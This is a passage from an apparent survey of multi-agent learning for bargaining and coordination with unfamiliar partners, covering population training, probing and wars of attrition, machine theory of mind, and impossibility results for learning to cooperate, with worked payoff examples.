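Probing lowers the score by less than one point with fixed partners and raises it by almost 29 with adaptive ones. The loss looks larger in the last two columns, where ConventionPlay gets 86% of what was possible with fixed partners instead of 95%. This suggests that the loss occurs mostly with partners with low-value conventions, who have little effect on the average score.

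When all eight actions were equally valuable, fictitious co-play also scored lower with adaptive partners (65.9) than with fixed ones (95.2). Settling for a poor convention can't explain that gap, so a likely cause is that two followers struggle to settle on any convention. In another of the paper's games, a simulated production line, agents trained by earlier methods sometimes got stuck because each waited for the other to commit.

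Some recent evaluations still leave out adaptive partners. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) keep each partner fixed to isolate how well one agent adapts. The agents they tested were supposed to learn from the history of play without further training, but even with fixed partners, they often scored below random baselines.

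### Filling the pool with fairness standards

Suppose the partners in the pool differ in their fairness standards. The agent is player 1 in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where matching on Bach (B) gives payoffs of (4, 1), matching on Stravinsky (S) gives (2, 2), and a mismatch gives both players nothing. Some of its fully trained partners always choose B and the rest always choose S. The best response is to match the partner from the second round onward, which earns 4 per round with the first group and 2 with the second.

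This is the right policy for that pool, but it gives every partner that opens with S the deal it wants, including partners that would have accepted Bach. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations of Battle of the Sexes, another name for this kind of game. One type of simulated player held firm and got its preferred equilibrium against every learning agent. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that partners can also learn to extort agents that adapt this way (see "Adapting to a partner without being exploited").

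Untrained snapshots prepare an Overcooked agent to help a clumsy partner, but they have a different effect in bargaining. In the concert game, an untrained partner chooses at random, so player 1 averages 2 per round from B and 1 from S. Its best response is to insist on B, its favourite, and this holds unless the partner chooses S more than two thirds of the time. Player 2 likewise does best against a random partner by insisting on S. Including more untrained partners could therefore make an agent firmer, even though the designer only meant to vary the partners' skill.

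Balancing the pool doesn't remove the designer's influence either. Self-play tends to find some conventions more often than others, so Sriraman and colleagues also tried giving each convention equal weight in training. This raised scores by up to 40% in a game where some conventions were hard to discover. But with fairness standards, the designer has to choose whether to give equal weight to each standard or to each deal. Two of the four standards in the concert game select a fair coin, so half the pool will want one if the standards are weighted equally, but only a third will if the deals are.

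### Worked example: testing a partner's resolve

A pool that includes partners who can yield would give the agent a reason to probe. Suppose player 1 has ten rounds left and player 2 is insisting on S. Player 2 is equally likely to be sincere and never switch, or to yield after two more mismatched rounds. The second kind of partner is the pretender from "Type-based reasoning: inferring a partner's fairness standard from its moves", with limited patience.

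If player 1 concedes immediately, it earns 2 in each of ten rounds. If it insists for the first two rounds, it earns nothing in them, and then either 4 or 2 in each of the remaining eight.

| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 concedes immediately | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Player 1 insists and player 2 yields | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Player 1 insists and player 2 is sincere | 16 | 16 | 32 |
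| Average if player 1 insists | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Player 1 earns 4 more points on average by insisting, assuming player 2 announces its decision before the third round. If player 1 has to choose B once more to learn this decision, it earns 14 instead of 16 with a sincere partner, and its average falls to 23, still more than 20.

In a common-payoff game, probing would help both players. If Bach gave each player 4 and Stravinsky gave each player 2, probing would raise both players' average payoffs from 20 to 24. In the bargaining game, it raises player 1's payoff by 4 and lowers player 2's by 8. Part of player 2's loss goes to player 1, and the rest is lost in the mismatched rounds.

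Both players would earn more by taking turns from the start (30 and 15 instead of 24 and 12). Player 1 can't find this deal by probing because it only tests whether its partner will accept Bach.

Whether an agent probes also depends on the reward the designer chooses. ConventionPlay steers toward the most valuable convention its partner can follow, and "most valuable" is well defined when both players get the same reward. Here, an agent trained on its own payoff would probe, whereas one trained on the sum of payoffs would concede, because the total averages 36 with probing and 40 without it, even though Bach has the larger total in any single round.

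More generally, suppose r rounds are left, a yielding partner holds out for k of them, and the probability that the partner is of this kind is y. Insisting for k rounds earns player 1 an average of

4(r − k)y + 2(r − k)(1 − y) = 2(r − k)(1 + y)

Conceding earns 2r, so probing pays if

y > k / (r − k)

With k = 2, y must exceed 2/3 when five rounds are left, 1/4 when ten are left and 1/9 when twenty are left. Because this threshold rises as fewer rounds remain, an agent that tests its partner should do so early.

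The training pool determines the agent's estimate of y. If 20% of the partners in the pool that insist on S eventually yield, an agent with ten rounds left learns to concede. If 30% do, it learns to hold out. When both agents meet a real partner that would yield after two rounds, the first earns 20 and the second earns 32, although their training pools were nearly the same. A designer who wants a tough negotiator can get one by adding partners that yield, without changing the agent's reward or telling anyone which fairness standard the agent favours.

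### When both sides hold out

The calculation assumes that player 2's patience is fixed. But if player 2 knows that player 1 will give up after two rounds, it can wait slightly longer and earn 16 instead of 8. Player 1 then also earns 16, less than the 20 it would have earned by conceding immediately.

ConventionPlay does not prepare its final agent for a partner that also probes, because its training partners are all at level 0 or level 1, and neither level probes. This is a smaller problem for teammates, because two probing teammates would usually steer toward the same convention. In the concert game, however, player 1 would steer toward Bach and player 2 toward Stravinsky.

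Economists call such a contest a war of attrition. Each side pays for every round of delay and hopes that the other will give in first. One equilibrium of the ten-round game is easy to work out if we treat time as continuous. With s rounds left, waiting costs player 1 the 2 points per round that it could have by conceding. If player 2 gives in, player 1 gains an extra 2 points per round for the rest of the game, or 2s in total. Player 1 is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding when

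(player 2's rate of conceding) × 2s = 2

which gives a rate of 1/s. Player 2 pays 1 point per round to wait and stands to gain s, so player 1's rate must also be 1/s. At this rate, each player is equally likely to give in at any moment during the ten rounds.

The first concession then comes after 3⅓ rounds on average, and the expected payoffs are 20 for player 1 and 10 for player 2. Both are a third lower than if the players had taken turns. Player 1 gains nothing by fighting, since it could have had 20 by conceding at the start. In other equilibria one player concedes immediately, which avoids the delay, but strangers may not agree on who should concede.

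The standard theory of such contests is Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's 2000 model, in which each side may be a stubborn type that never lowers its demand, and flexible players can benefit by imitating that type. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021), which extends the model, explains that bargaining with this uncertainty leads to a war of attrition with a unique equilibrium.

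When stubborn types are very rare, the theory predicts that the player with the lower concession rate will concede at the start with probability close to 1 (*Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, 2022). The two rates are equal in the concert game, so this result does not determine who gives in. If Bach paid (5, 1) instead, winning would bring player 1 an extra 3 points per round rather than 2, and player 2 would need to concede only two thirds as often to keep player 1 waiting. Player 2 would then have the lower rate and would almost certainly give in at the start. The theory assumes that bargaining has no fixed deadline and that delay makes every deal less valuable.

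Private information can bring the delay back. In the same paper's model, a seller with high production costs can demand the entire surplus, and the buyer concedes only after some time. An agent trained with a pool of such sellers would learn that waiting is sometimes necessary, but would reach deals more slowly with everyone else.

### Population training in negotiation games

Several experiments have trained negotiators with a range of partners, though none used fictitious co-play exactly as Strouse and colleagues describe it. In an early example, Chang (2020, *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents to divide several resources. Those trained against opponents whose demands simply fell over time learned to exploit them, while those trained against opponents that returned concessions in kind reached fairer deals, sometimes by making threats that are not credible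 under standard game theory.

Training against a more varied pool of opponents doesn't always produce a better negotiator. In *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024) first trained an agent with four simple opponents: three that lowered their demands over time at different speeds and one that made random offers. The agent did well with all of them, even on negotiation problems it had never seen. They then added opponents from a 2022 negotiation competition and trained a new agent with the larger pool. The new agent did much worse with every opponent, including the simple ones.

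They suggest that their agent could not tell its opponents apart well enough because it saw only the latest offers and how often each side had made each kind of offer. They also note that competition agents often play a "game of chicken", waiting for the other side to give in before the deadline. The rules encourage this because a deal in the last of 40 rounds is worth as much as the same deal in the first, so waiting carries no penalty until the negotiation is about to fail.

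Some agents face rivals as well as a negotiating partner. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, a tournament study from November 2026, reports that a policy trained only on isolated negotiations saw its rate of successful matches collapse once rival agents competed for scarce demand. The same type of policy avoided the collapse when trained with rivals, but then failed because some of its inputs had different values in deployment than in training.

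An agent can also do well with a new partner but fail to reach many deals. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a language model as a buyer and tested it with a stronger seller it had not faced in training. The buyer's average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for a buyer that used the seller's model. It reached a deal in 75% of negotiations. Some other buyers reached a deal more often but conceded more.

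*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest test of population training with people. The test used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players have up to ten turns to divide a set of books, hats and balls. The whole set is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the individual items differently and don't know each other's values. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

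Their method builds a pool of agents by repeatedly training a new agent as a best response to a weighted mix of the existing ones and adding it to the pool. They trained over 100 agents with different weighting rules and goals, and chose four based on their results against other agents: two that earned the most for themselves, one with the highest combined payoff and one with the most equal payoffs. These four and a fifth agent trained only in self-play then played 547 games with 129 people, who earned real money for their points.

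| Agent | Average payoff to people | Average payoff to agent | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive, first | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive, second | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People who played each other averaged 6.93, and only the fair agent came close to this combined result. In Overcooked, self-play agents are poor partners, and every failure lowers their own score too. Here the self-play agent had the highest average payoff of the five, although its margin of error overlaps with those of the cooperative and fair agents. A firm that looked only at its own agent's earnings would have had no clear reason to replace it. But people earned about 1.5 points less with it than with the fair agent, a difference well outside the margins of error.

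The fair agent had relatively equal payoffs with other agents but the largest gap in average payoff with its human partners. It earned 1.41 points less than they did, while the first competitive agent earned 0.35 more than its human partners. The study can't show how much of these results was due to the training pool, because the four pool-trained agents also planned ahead during play and the self-play agent did not.

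No published experiment seems to have trained a bargainer with ConventionPlay's mix of fixed and adaptive partners, but a suitable test already exists. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, includes repeated Bach or Stravinsky with several kinds of partner. One keeps choosing its own favourite, so the agent has to recognise this and give way. Another imperfectly copies the agent, so the agent can keep choosing its own favourite. Others take turns. An agent that had only learned to follow could do well with the first kind of partner but still accept its less preferred concert with the partner that copies it.

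## Machine theory of mind: predicting what a partner will accept

Type-based agents rely on a designer's list of hypotheses about their partner, and fictitious co-play trains a response without an explicit description of the partner. Machine theory of mind is an attempt to learn descriptions of partners from examples. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. A negotiator with this ability could predict which offers a stranger will accept before making any.

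### A network that learns to model strangers

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an observer network called ToMnet. It watches an unfamiliar agent in some past episodes and at the start of a new one, and then predicts what the agent will do next. It has three parts:

- The **character net** turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total summarises the agent's lasting traits.
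- The **mental state net** combines this summary with the agent's moves so far in the current episode. Its output summarises what the agent may currently know or intend.
- The **prediction net** takes both summaries and the current situation, and gives probabilities for the agent's next move and for the object it will end up taking.

The researchers trained all three parts together on many different agents. In most experiments they scored only the predictions of behaviour, so they didn't have to list the possible traits in advance. Later networks such as Trait-ToM and ToMnet-G keep the three-part design, according to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023).

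In one experiment, agents moved through small mazes that contained four objects, and each agent valued the objects differently. ToMnet learned to infer which object an agent wanted. In a later version, 20% of the agents received a penalty for each step that was fifty times as large as the others', so they usually took the nearest object. If an agent had made a long detour to an object, ToMnet predicted with high confidence that it would seek the same object again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the prediction was less certain, because the agent might have preferred that object or might only have been avoiding a longer walk.

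ToMnet also divided one kind of maze-running agent into two groups that its designers had not noticed, one exploring clockwise and the other anticlockwise. In another test, objects sometimes swapped places where the agent could not see them. Although ToMnet's input included the whole maze, it correctly predicted that the agent would head for the object's old location, even when its training included no swaps. A negotiator with a similar skill could recognise when a partner has refused a good offer because it is mistaken about what the offer is worth.

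However, a network trained to predict behaviour has no reason to separate two causes that produce the same behaviour. ToMnet could not tell which object a blind agent preferred, for example, since such an agent cannot act on its preference. In the concert game, player 2's choice of Stravinsky has at least four possible causes:

| Why player 2 chooses Stravinsky | A test that would help to identify this cause |
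|---|---|
| Preference: Stravinsky pays it more | Change the payoffs so that Bach pays it more, and see if it switches |
| Norm: it thinks equal payoffs are fair | Make the same change, and see if it stays with Stravinsky |
| False belief: it wrongly expects player 1 to choose Stravinsky | Tell it player 1's plan |
| Bluff: it wants player 1 to give way | Keep choosing Bach |

ToMnet only observes, so its data include the results of such tests only if someone else happens to run them. Rabinowitz and colleagues left two steps to later work, placing the network inside an agent that acts and distinguishing prosocial agents from adversarial ones. They trained one version to predict agents' beliefs, but its training data had to include the agents' own reports of those beliefs. The equivalent in bargaining would be a record of the worst deal each partner would actually have accepted, which partners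 have good reason to hide.

The character net also ignores the order of past episodes because it sums over them. A partner that grew tougher over five negotiations would look the same as one that had the same five in reverse and grew softer. This doesn't matter if traits are fixed, but Xiang and colleagues found that people's fairness standards can shift with experience.

### From "what will you accept?" to "what do you think I will accept?"

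ToMnet's predictions leave out the observer's own influence. In a negotiation, the partner may be modelling the agent too. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, compared agents that take this into account to different degrees:

- A zero-order agent learns which offers tend to succeed, without considering why.
- A first-order agent asks what its partner wants, and interprets the partner's offers accordingly.
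- A second-order agent also asks what its own offers will lead the partner to believe about it.

The agents played Coloured Trails, a trading game on a board of 25 coloured tiles. Each player starts in the centre with four coloured chips and a private goal at least three steps away, and gives up a chip of the matching colour to enter a tile. A player earns 100 points for each step toward its goal, 500 for reaching it and 50 for every unused chip. Before moving, the players take turns proposing how to redistribute the chips until one accepts or withdraws. Both players lose 1 point for each round of offers.

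In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take two steps and has two grey chips left over, for a score of 300. It needs one white chip to reach its goal, and its partner has three. Offering both grey chips for one white chip would bring its score to 800. Asking for two white chips in return for one grey would bring it to 900. If b is the probability that the partner accepts, a zero-order agent values an offer at

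b × (score with the deal) + (1 − b) × (score without it)

This comes to 300 + 500b for the modest offer and 300 + 600b for the ambitious one. The agent therefore makes the ambitious offer only if it thinks that offer is more than five sixths as likely to succeed as the modest one.

A first-order agent can do better by working out the partner's goal. Suppose it could also give away its two grey chips and a black one for two white chips, which would again leave it with 800. If the partner's goal is in the bottom left corner, the partner gains only 50 from the modest offer but 200 from this one. The agent can therefore make its offer more attractive without lowering its own score. It infers the goal from the partner's proposals by assuming that nobody proposes a trade that would lower their own score.

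A second-order agent also chooses how much its offers reveal about its goal. Of two possible opening offers in the paper, one would rule out five locations for the goal and the other only two. The first would help the partner find a trade that suits both, while the second would leave the partner less certain of the goal, so the agent could exaggerate the value of chips it already has. The agent has no preference for honesty and picks the offer it expects to earn more from.

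In the simulations, first-order theory of mind was of limited use, while second-order theory of mind helped agents greatly. People who negotiated with these agents also used second-order reasoning spontaneously when their partner was capable of it. But deeper reasoning is not always better. De Weerd and colleagues describe simulations of Battle of the Sexes by Devaine and colleagues in which the population settled at two thirds second-order and one third first-order agents.

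Every agent in Coloured Trails wants only a high score, so the game tests whether agents can infer payoffs, not fairness standards. Suppose a partner rejects a trade that would give it 50 points and the agent 500, because it considers the division unfair. An agent that assumes its partner wants only a high score cannot represent that reason. It could conclude that the partner's goal is somewhere else, and offer different chips when it should have offered more.

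### Inferring guilt in a trust game

Models of the trust game include fairness. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, kept only the part of the Fehr-Schmidt formula that covers the dislike of being ahead. A player's utility is its own payoff minus g times any lead it has over its partner, where g, called "guilt", can be 0, 0.4 or 1. Each player knows its own g and begins by treating the partner's three possible values as equally likely.

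If the investor sends all 20 units, the trustee has 60. Keeping everything gives it a utility of 60 − 60g, and returning half gives it 30. In the last round, a trustee with g = 1 therefore returns half, while one with g = 0.4 keeps everything and gets 36. But in earlier rounds, the trustee with g = 0.4 may gain by behaving as if it felt more guilt.

In the simulations, trustees that modelled the investor's beliefs and planned seven rounds ahead began by returning more than a fair split, then kept more for themselves once the investor was sending large amounts. An investor that estimated the trustee's guilt, but did not consider that the trustee might be trying to influence the estimate, kept believing the trustee's guilt was high until almost the end. A more sophisticated investor cut its offers soon after the trustee became greedy, but remained unsure which kind of trustee it had met.

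How far ahead players planned mattered as much as their depth of reasoning. A sophisticated investor that looked only two rounds ahead lost out for almost the entire game to a trustee that looked seven ahead. Trustees with short horizons struggled to sustain deception because they became greedy too early. Hula and colleagues could study long horizons because their algorithm made them computationally feasible. The earlier model by Ray and colleagues (2008) had only two levels of guilt and a two-round planning horizon.

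The researchers recovered each player's true guilt very reliably when they analysed complete simulated games. They could see the trustee's final, greedy moves, and they knew exactly what kinds of player could have produced the data. An investor in the middle of a game has less information and, like any negotiator, has to decide how much to trust its partner before those moves happen.

The model predicted real people's choices modestly better than chance. Hula and colleagues applied it to games between 195 pairs of people and grouped each player's options into five categories, so random guessing would give each actual choice a probability of 20%. Their reported likelihoods for the model work out to about 31% per choice. They do not claim that guilt is the only explanation for generosity, although it would explain why many trustees return an even split in the last round.

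### The Bargaining Table

In the Bargaining Table, players cannot learn from each other's moves. Several discs of different values lie on a 9 × 9 board, along with one square for each player. Both players silently assign every disc to one of the two squares. If they agree about a disc, the player whose square they chose receives its full value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

Let q be the probability that the partner assigns a disc worth v to the agent. The agent's expected payoffs are

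claiming the disc: qv − 0.2v(1 − q)

giving it up: −0.2vq

Giving up a disc can also bring a penalty, because the partner may give it up too. Claiming is better whenever q, the probability that the partner gives up the disc, is above 1/7. The penalty is so small that claiming is worthwhile even when the partner will probably claim the disc too. If the penalty were 90% of the disc's value, q would have to be above about 0.32.

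Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, collected choices from 93 students on ten fixed boards. The obvious focal point is to give each disc to the nearer square, and anyone who did this on all ten boards, with a partner who did the same, would earn 52 points. The researchers then replaced one player in each pair with an agent:

- The **cooperative** agent gives every disc to the nearer square.
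- The **greedy** agent claims every disc.
- The **value-orientation** agent is cooperative if its partner scores as prosocial on a questionnaire about dividing money, and greedy otherwise.
- The **adaptive** agent estimates the probability that its partner will follow the nearness rule on this board. It plays cooperatively with that probability and greedily the rest of the time.

The adaptive agent's estimates came from a model trained on 38 other students. In cross-validation, the model predicted whether someone would follow the nearness rule with 85% accuracy, or 67.9% without the questionnaire score. Always guessing that people would not follow the rule would have been right 65.5% of the time, so the layout of the board added very little. The 85% may overstate the model's accuracy for strangers, because the researchers split the data by individual choices. The same student could appear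 in both the training and test data, and the questionnaire score may have helped the model recognise that student.

The questionnaire does not identify a fairness standard either. Mizrahi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a wish to help others from a dislike of inequality. A partner who knew the questionnaire's purpose would also have a reason to give prosocial answers, since those make the agent more cooperative.

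The original study reported only the agents' own earnings. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) recalculated both sides' payoffs from the same data and added a language model, GPT-oss-120B, which read a description of each board. The table gives average totals over the ten boards.

| First player | First player's total | Human partner's total | Sum |
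|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Greedy | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Cooperative | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that the adaptive agent earned more than every other agent, but in this recalculation the greedy agent is slightly ahead. The greedy agent did well because people were accommodating. It differs from the cooperative agent only on the discs nearer to the partner, and the two agents' totals imply that people gave up about 22% of the value of those discs, well above the threshold of one seventh. Two greedy agents playing each other would contest every disc and lose 20.8 points each.

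The recalculated figures for the value-orientation agent are harder to interpret. Its partners did slightly worse than the greedy agent's (−11.2), even though it was supposed to cooperate with prosocial partners. The reconstruction may therefore contain an error.

People made their choices before any agent took part, so nobody could respond to the greedy agent by claiming more. The adaptive agent's results are therefore a best case for a predictor whose partners do not know about it.

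### More reasoning did not help the language models

GPT-oss-120B behaved much like the cooperative agent. It and the smaller GPT-oss-20B each earned 28.5 points, averaged over different amounts of reasoning, but their human partners averaged 32.0 points with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller one. The larger model's better choices therefore benefited its partners almost entirely. When it was told to maximise its own payoff, its average fell to 27.3 points, about 10 below that of the simple greedy rule.

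Aharon and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. Across both model sizes, the models averaged 28.2 points with little reasoning, 28.3 with a medium amount and 29.0 with a lot. Their partners' payoffs did not rise or fall steadily as reasoning increased.

More reasoning did not improve tacit coordination in pure coordination games either, and sometimes made it worse. In these games, the players had to pick the same item from a short list and had no conflict of interest. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. When one prompt asked it to think like someone from Nottingham, it often picked the year 1978 over the more obvious 2000 because the local football club had won the league in 1978.

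A likely reason is that extra reasoning can produce more candidate focal points without showing which one the partner will find obvious. The tests of reasoning effort used only the two GPT-oss models, which are well behind today's best systems, so stronger models might benefit more from extra reasoning.

### Choosing a response with a classifier

TBS (Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses theory of mind to select a policy instead of planning each move. According to Sriraman and colleagues, it measures how similar training partners are by the scores they achieve, trains several best responses, and uses a theory-of-mind classifier to choose among them during play. Sriraman and colleagues discuss TBS as a method for cooperative tasks and mention no test of it with conflicting payoffs. Their own tests give both players the same reward.

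In bargaining, the classifier probably couldn't distinguish some partners that training scores could. A sincere egalitarian and a pretender who would eventually accept Bach earn different scores with a training partner that insists on Bach, so comparing scores could separate them. During play, the classifier has only their moves as input, and these are the same until somebody insists on Bach, so it has the same identification problem as a type-based agent.

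### Fair offers and lowest acceptable offers

A model that predicts what a partner considers fair can also predict the least that partner will accept. Suppose a proposer is dividing $20 and has correctly estimated α, the responder's dislike of being behind. With the acceptance formula from "Type-based reasoning: inferring a partner's fairness standard from its moves" and τ = 2, the whole-dollar offer that earns the proposer the most on average is $7 if α is 0.5 and $9 if α is 2. Both responders judge unfairness by the distance from an even split, but the more tolerant one gets less because it is less likely to refuse the same low offer.

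A proposer that wanted an even split could offer $10 without estimating α. But withholding the model from negotiators is not a good general solution, because in games like the concert game an agent needs to predict its partner's standard to reach any deal. The agent's objective is what matters, and it may be hard to infer from the agent's own earnings. In the Bargaining Table, the four artificial agents in the table earned totals of 29 to 37.5 as first player, while their partners' totals ranged from −11 to 34. A firm that wanted to know how its agent was using its predictions would have to look at the partners' payoffs too.

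Partners who know about the model also have a reason to mislead it. If the tolerant responder could pass for the intolerant one by rejecting a single $7 offer, it would get $2 more in every later deal and recover the lost $7 after four deals.

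## Learning a population's bargaining norms by watching it

Before joining a group, an agent can watch its members deal with one another. A newcomer to a country can see which side of the road people drive on, and a new trading program can study past sales. Some evidence of this kind seems necessary, because no agent can learn during play to cooperate with every possible partner. In bargaining, however, past deals show what people accept from each other, which can differ from what they consider fair.

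### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, studied a learner that plays the same game forever with a partner whose strategy it doesn't know. They measured the learner's adaptive regret, which is how far its average payoff falls short of what it would have earned by playing the best single action from the start, given how the partner would have reacted to that action.

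A partner that never forgives can make regret unavoidable from the first move. In one of their examples, the learner plays left or right. It gets 2 for matching its partner, 0 for a mismatch, and 1 whenever the partner plays a third, safe action. One possible partner plays left until the learner plays right, then plays safe forever. Another does the same with left and right swapped. Whichever move the learner makes first, one of these partners would play safe from then on. The best the learner can do is choose at random, which gives it an average of 1.5 with each partner instead of the 2 it would get by always matching.

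Loftin and Oliehoek then considered only forgiving partners. If the learner commits to one action for good, such a partner gives it the same long-run average payoff whatever happened earlier. They proved that every learning algorithm still fails with some forgiving partner.

The proof uses a partner designed for the specific learning algorithm. Consider a game with ten levers in which the learner gets 1 if both players pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner always settles on one lever eventually. The partner pulls levers at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, if the learner has settled on the lever it was least likely to settle on, the partner pulls that lever too. Otherwise, the partner keeps choosing at random. The learner has at most a one in ten chance of having settled on that lever, so it averages at most about 0.2 per round. Pulling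 that lever from the start would have earned it 1 per round in the long run.

A learner that never stops trying other levers fails for a different reason. Its partner works out how long the learner will probably stay with its current lever, and chooses at random until that time has passed. The partner would then match the learner for as long as it stayed, but by then the learner has nearly always switched. The learner averages about 0.1, although it would score 1 in the long run by sticking with any lever.

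Some algorithms leave it to chance whether they ever settle. To cover every case in a game with N actions, Loftin and Oliehoek proved that some forgiving partner causes a regret of at least

½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be as small as one likes. This is about 0.32 for ten levers and approaches 0.5 as N grows. It is zero for two actions, so the theorem does not cover the concert game. When an algorithm leaves settling to chance, the partner may also need to do calculations that no computer could finish. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable forgiving partner.

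A teammate with the same payoff as the learner would have no reason to behave like this, since each mismatch would lower both their payoffs equally, but a bargaining partner might. In the ten-round example in "Fictitious co-play: training against a population of bargainers", player 2 earned 16 instead of 8 by waiting slightly longer than player 1 was willing to, and much the same tactic defeats a learner that keeps exploring.

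Getting around the impossibility requires assuming something about the partner. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, found that a similar kind of regret grows in proportion to the game's length in the worst case. They get better guarantees by limiting players' memory, so that similar histories lead to similar behaviour. This excludes a negotiator who never forgets an insulting first offer. One of their algorithms also needs opponents to change strategy slowly.

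### What a newcomer can assume about a group

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, instead make assumptions about a whole population. Their games suit bargaining better than most in this field because the players' payoffs can differ and are private. They assume that members of the population have two properties.

- **Consistency:** a member does nearly as well against any partner as the best single action would have done against that partner's actual moves. The average shortfall, called external regret, is at most ε per round with probability at least 1 − δ.
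- **Compatibility:** when two members meet, they do nearly as well as in some efficient equilibrium. With probability at least 1 − δ, neither player's average payoff is more than ε below what that equilibrium pays.

For example, if player 1 chooses Bach for 20 rounds of the concert game while player 2 always chooses Stravinsky, player 2 earns nothing. It would have earned 20 by always choosing Bach, so its external regret is 1 per round. Consistency therefore rules out a player 2 that holds out forever, at least if it cares only about its own payoff.

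The formal definition of compatibility is awkward for bargaining because it refers to equilibria of a single round. If members alternate between the concerts, their average payoffs are (3, 1.5). Player 1 gets less than at Bach and player 2 gets less than at Stravinsky, so a population that takes turns does not meet the definition unless ε is large. The later proof requires only that the partner get about as much as in its own worst efficient equilibrium, and taking turns easily satisfies this.

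A newcomer needs the population to be both consistent and compatible. Consistent players can settle on an inefficient outcome, such as the equilibrium of the concert game in which both randomise separately, and watching them would never reveal a better one. Compatible players that aren't consistent can punish a single mistake for the rest of the game. The newcomer would then have to imitate a member perfectly, and the number of examples it needs to do so grows exponentially with the length of the game.

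Consistency is also a questionable description of people. According to *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023), most real agents, including humans, are unlikely to use a learning algorithm that guarantees low external regret. The requirement can also exclude sensible behaviour. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Liu and colleagues analyse, two tit-for-tat players average 0.6 each, while players who minimise external regret end up defecting and get 0.2. Tit-for-tat has high external regret because external regret is calculated as if defecting would provoke no retaliation.

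### The secret handshake

Consistency and compatibility are not enough for a newcomer to cooperate with a population it has not watched. Loftin and colleagues show this with a population that uses a secret handshake. In the first k rounds, its members use coded moves to signal their payoffs to each other, and then they play the equilibrium that their convention assigns to that pair of payoffs. If a partner's opening moves don't fit the code, members switch to a cautious learning rule that keeps their regret low. A newcomer who fails the handshake may therefore never learn its partner's payoffs.

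If each player has N actions, a round can go in N² ways, so there are N²ᵏ possible handshakes. Suppose the newcomer has seen M of them, all are equally likely, and each carries a different pair of types. With an unfamiliar handshake it can only guess, and it guesses its k moves correctly with probability 1/Nᵏ. It therefore fails with probability

(1 − 1/Nᵏ) × (1 − M/N²ᵏ)

Keeping this below δ requires

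M ≥ N²ᵏ − δN³ᵏ/(Nᵏ − 1)

which is roughly (1 − δ)N²ᵏ. The theorem in the paper gives this growth rate, but the proof arrives at N³ᵏ, which can't be right because only N²ᵏ handshakes exist. With two actions and a 10% limit on failure, the newcomer must have seen at least 919 of the 1,024 possible five-round handshakes. For ten rounds, it needs about 944,000 of roughly 1.05 million. It would have to watch many more games than that, since some handshakes would come up repeatedly.

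Real groups are unlikely to use codes this arbitrary, but a newcomer's small mistakes can still change how people treat it. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that assigns work unfairly to employees who have told it about their personal constraints, so they stop telling it. If the assistant learned only from conversations between people, its training data may include no examples of people withholding information in this way, so it may not ask about constraints that employees haven't mentioned.

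### Imitate, then commit

Loftin and colleagues propose a strategy that imitates the population only at the start of the game:

1. Collect records of members playing each other, including both players' types, meaning their payoffs.
2. For the first m rounds, copy what a member with the agent's own payoffs did after the same history. If the records contain no such history, choose at random.
3. Look at which pairs of actions came up in those m rounds, and use them to choose a fixed way of playing.
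4. Play that way for the rest of the game.

The strategy relies on the population's consistency. Once the agent commits, a consistent partner can't keep responding badly for long, so the partner's play should end up close to a best response.

In step 3, the agent picks one of its partner's m moves at random and commits to the move it played whenever the partner made that one. If the pair always chose Stravinsky, the agent commits to Stravinsky. If they took turns, the agent is equally likely to commit to Bach or Stravinsky for the rest of the game. Once the partner matches it, the average payoffs over many games are still (3, 1.5), as with taking turns. But within a single game, player 2 gets the same payoff in every remaining round, either 1 or 2. A population that alternates because it wants to balance the two outcomes within each game would not consider this equivalent.

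Loftin and colleagues measure success by altruistic regret. Per round, it is

partner's payoff in its worst efficient equilibrium − partner's actual average payoff

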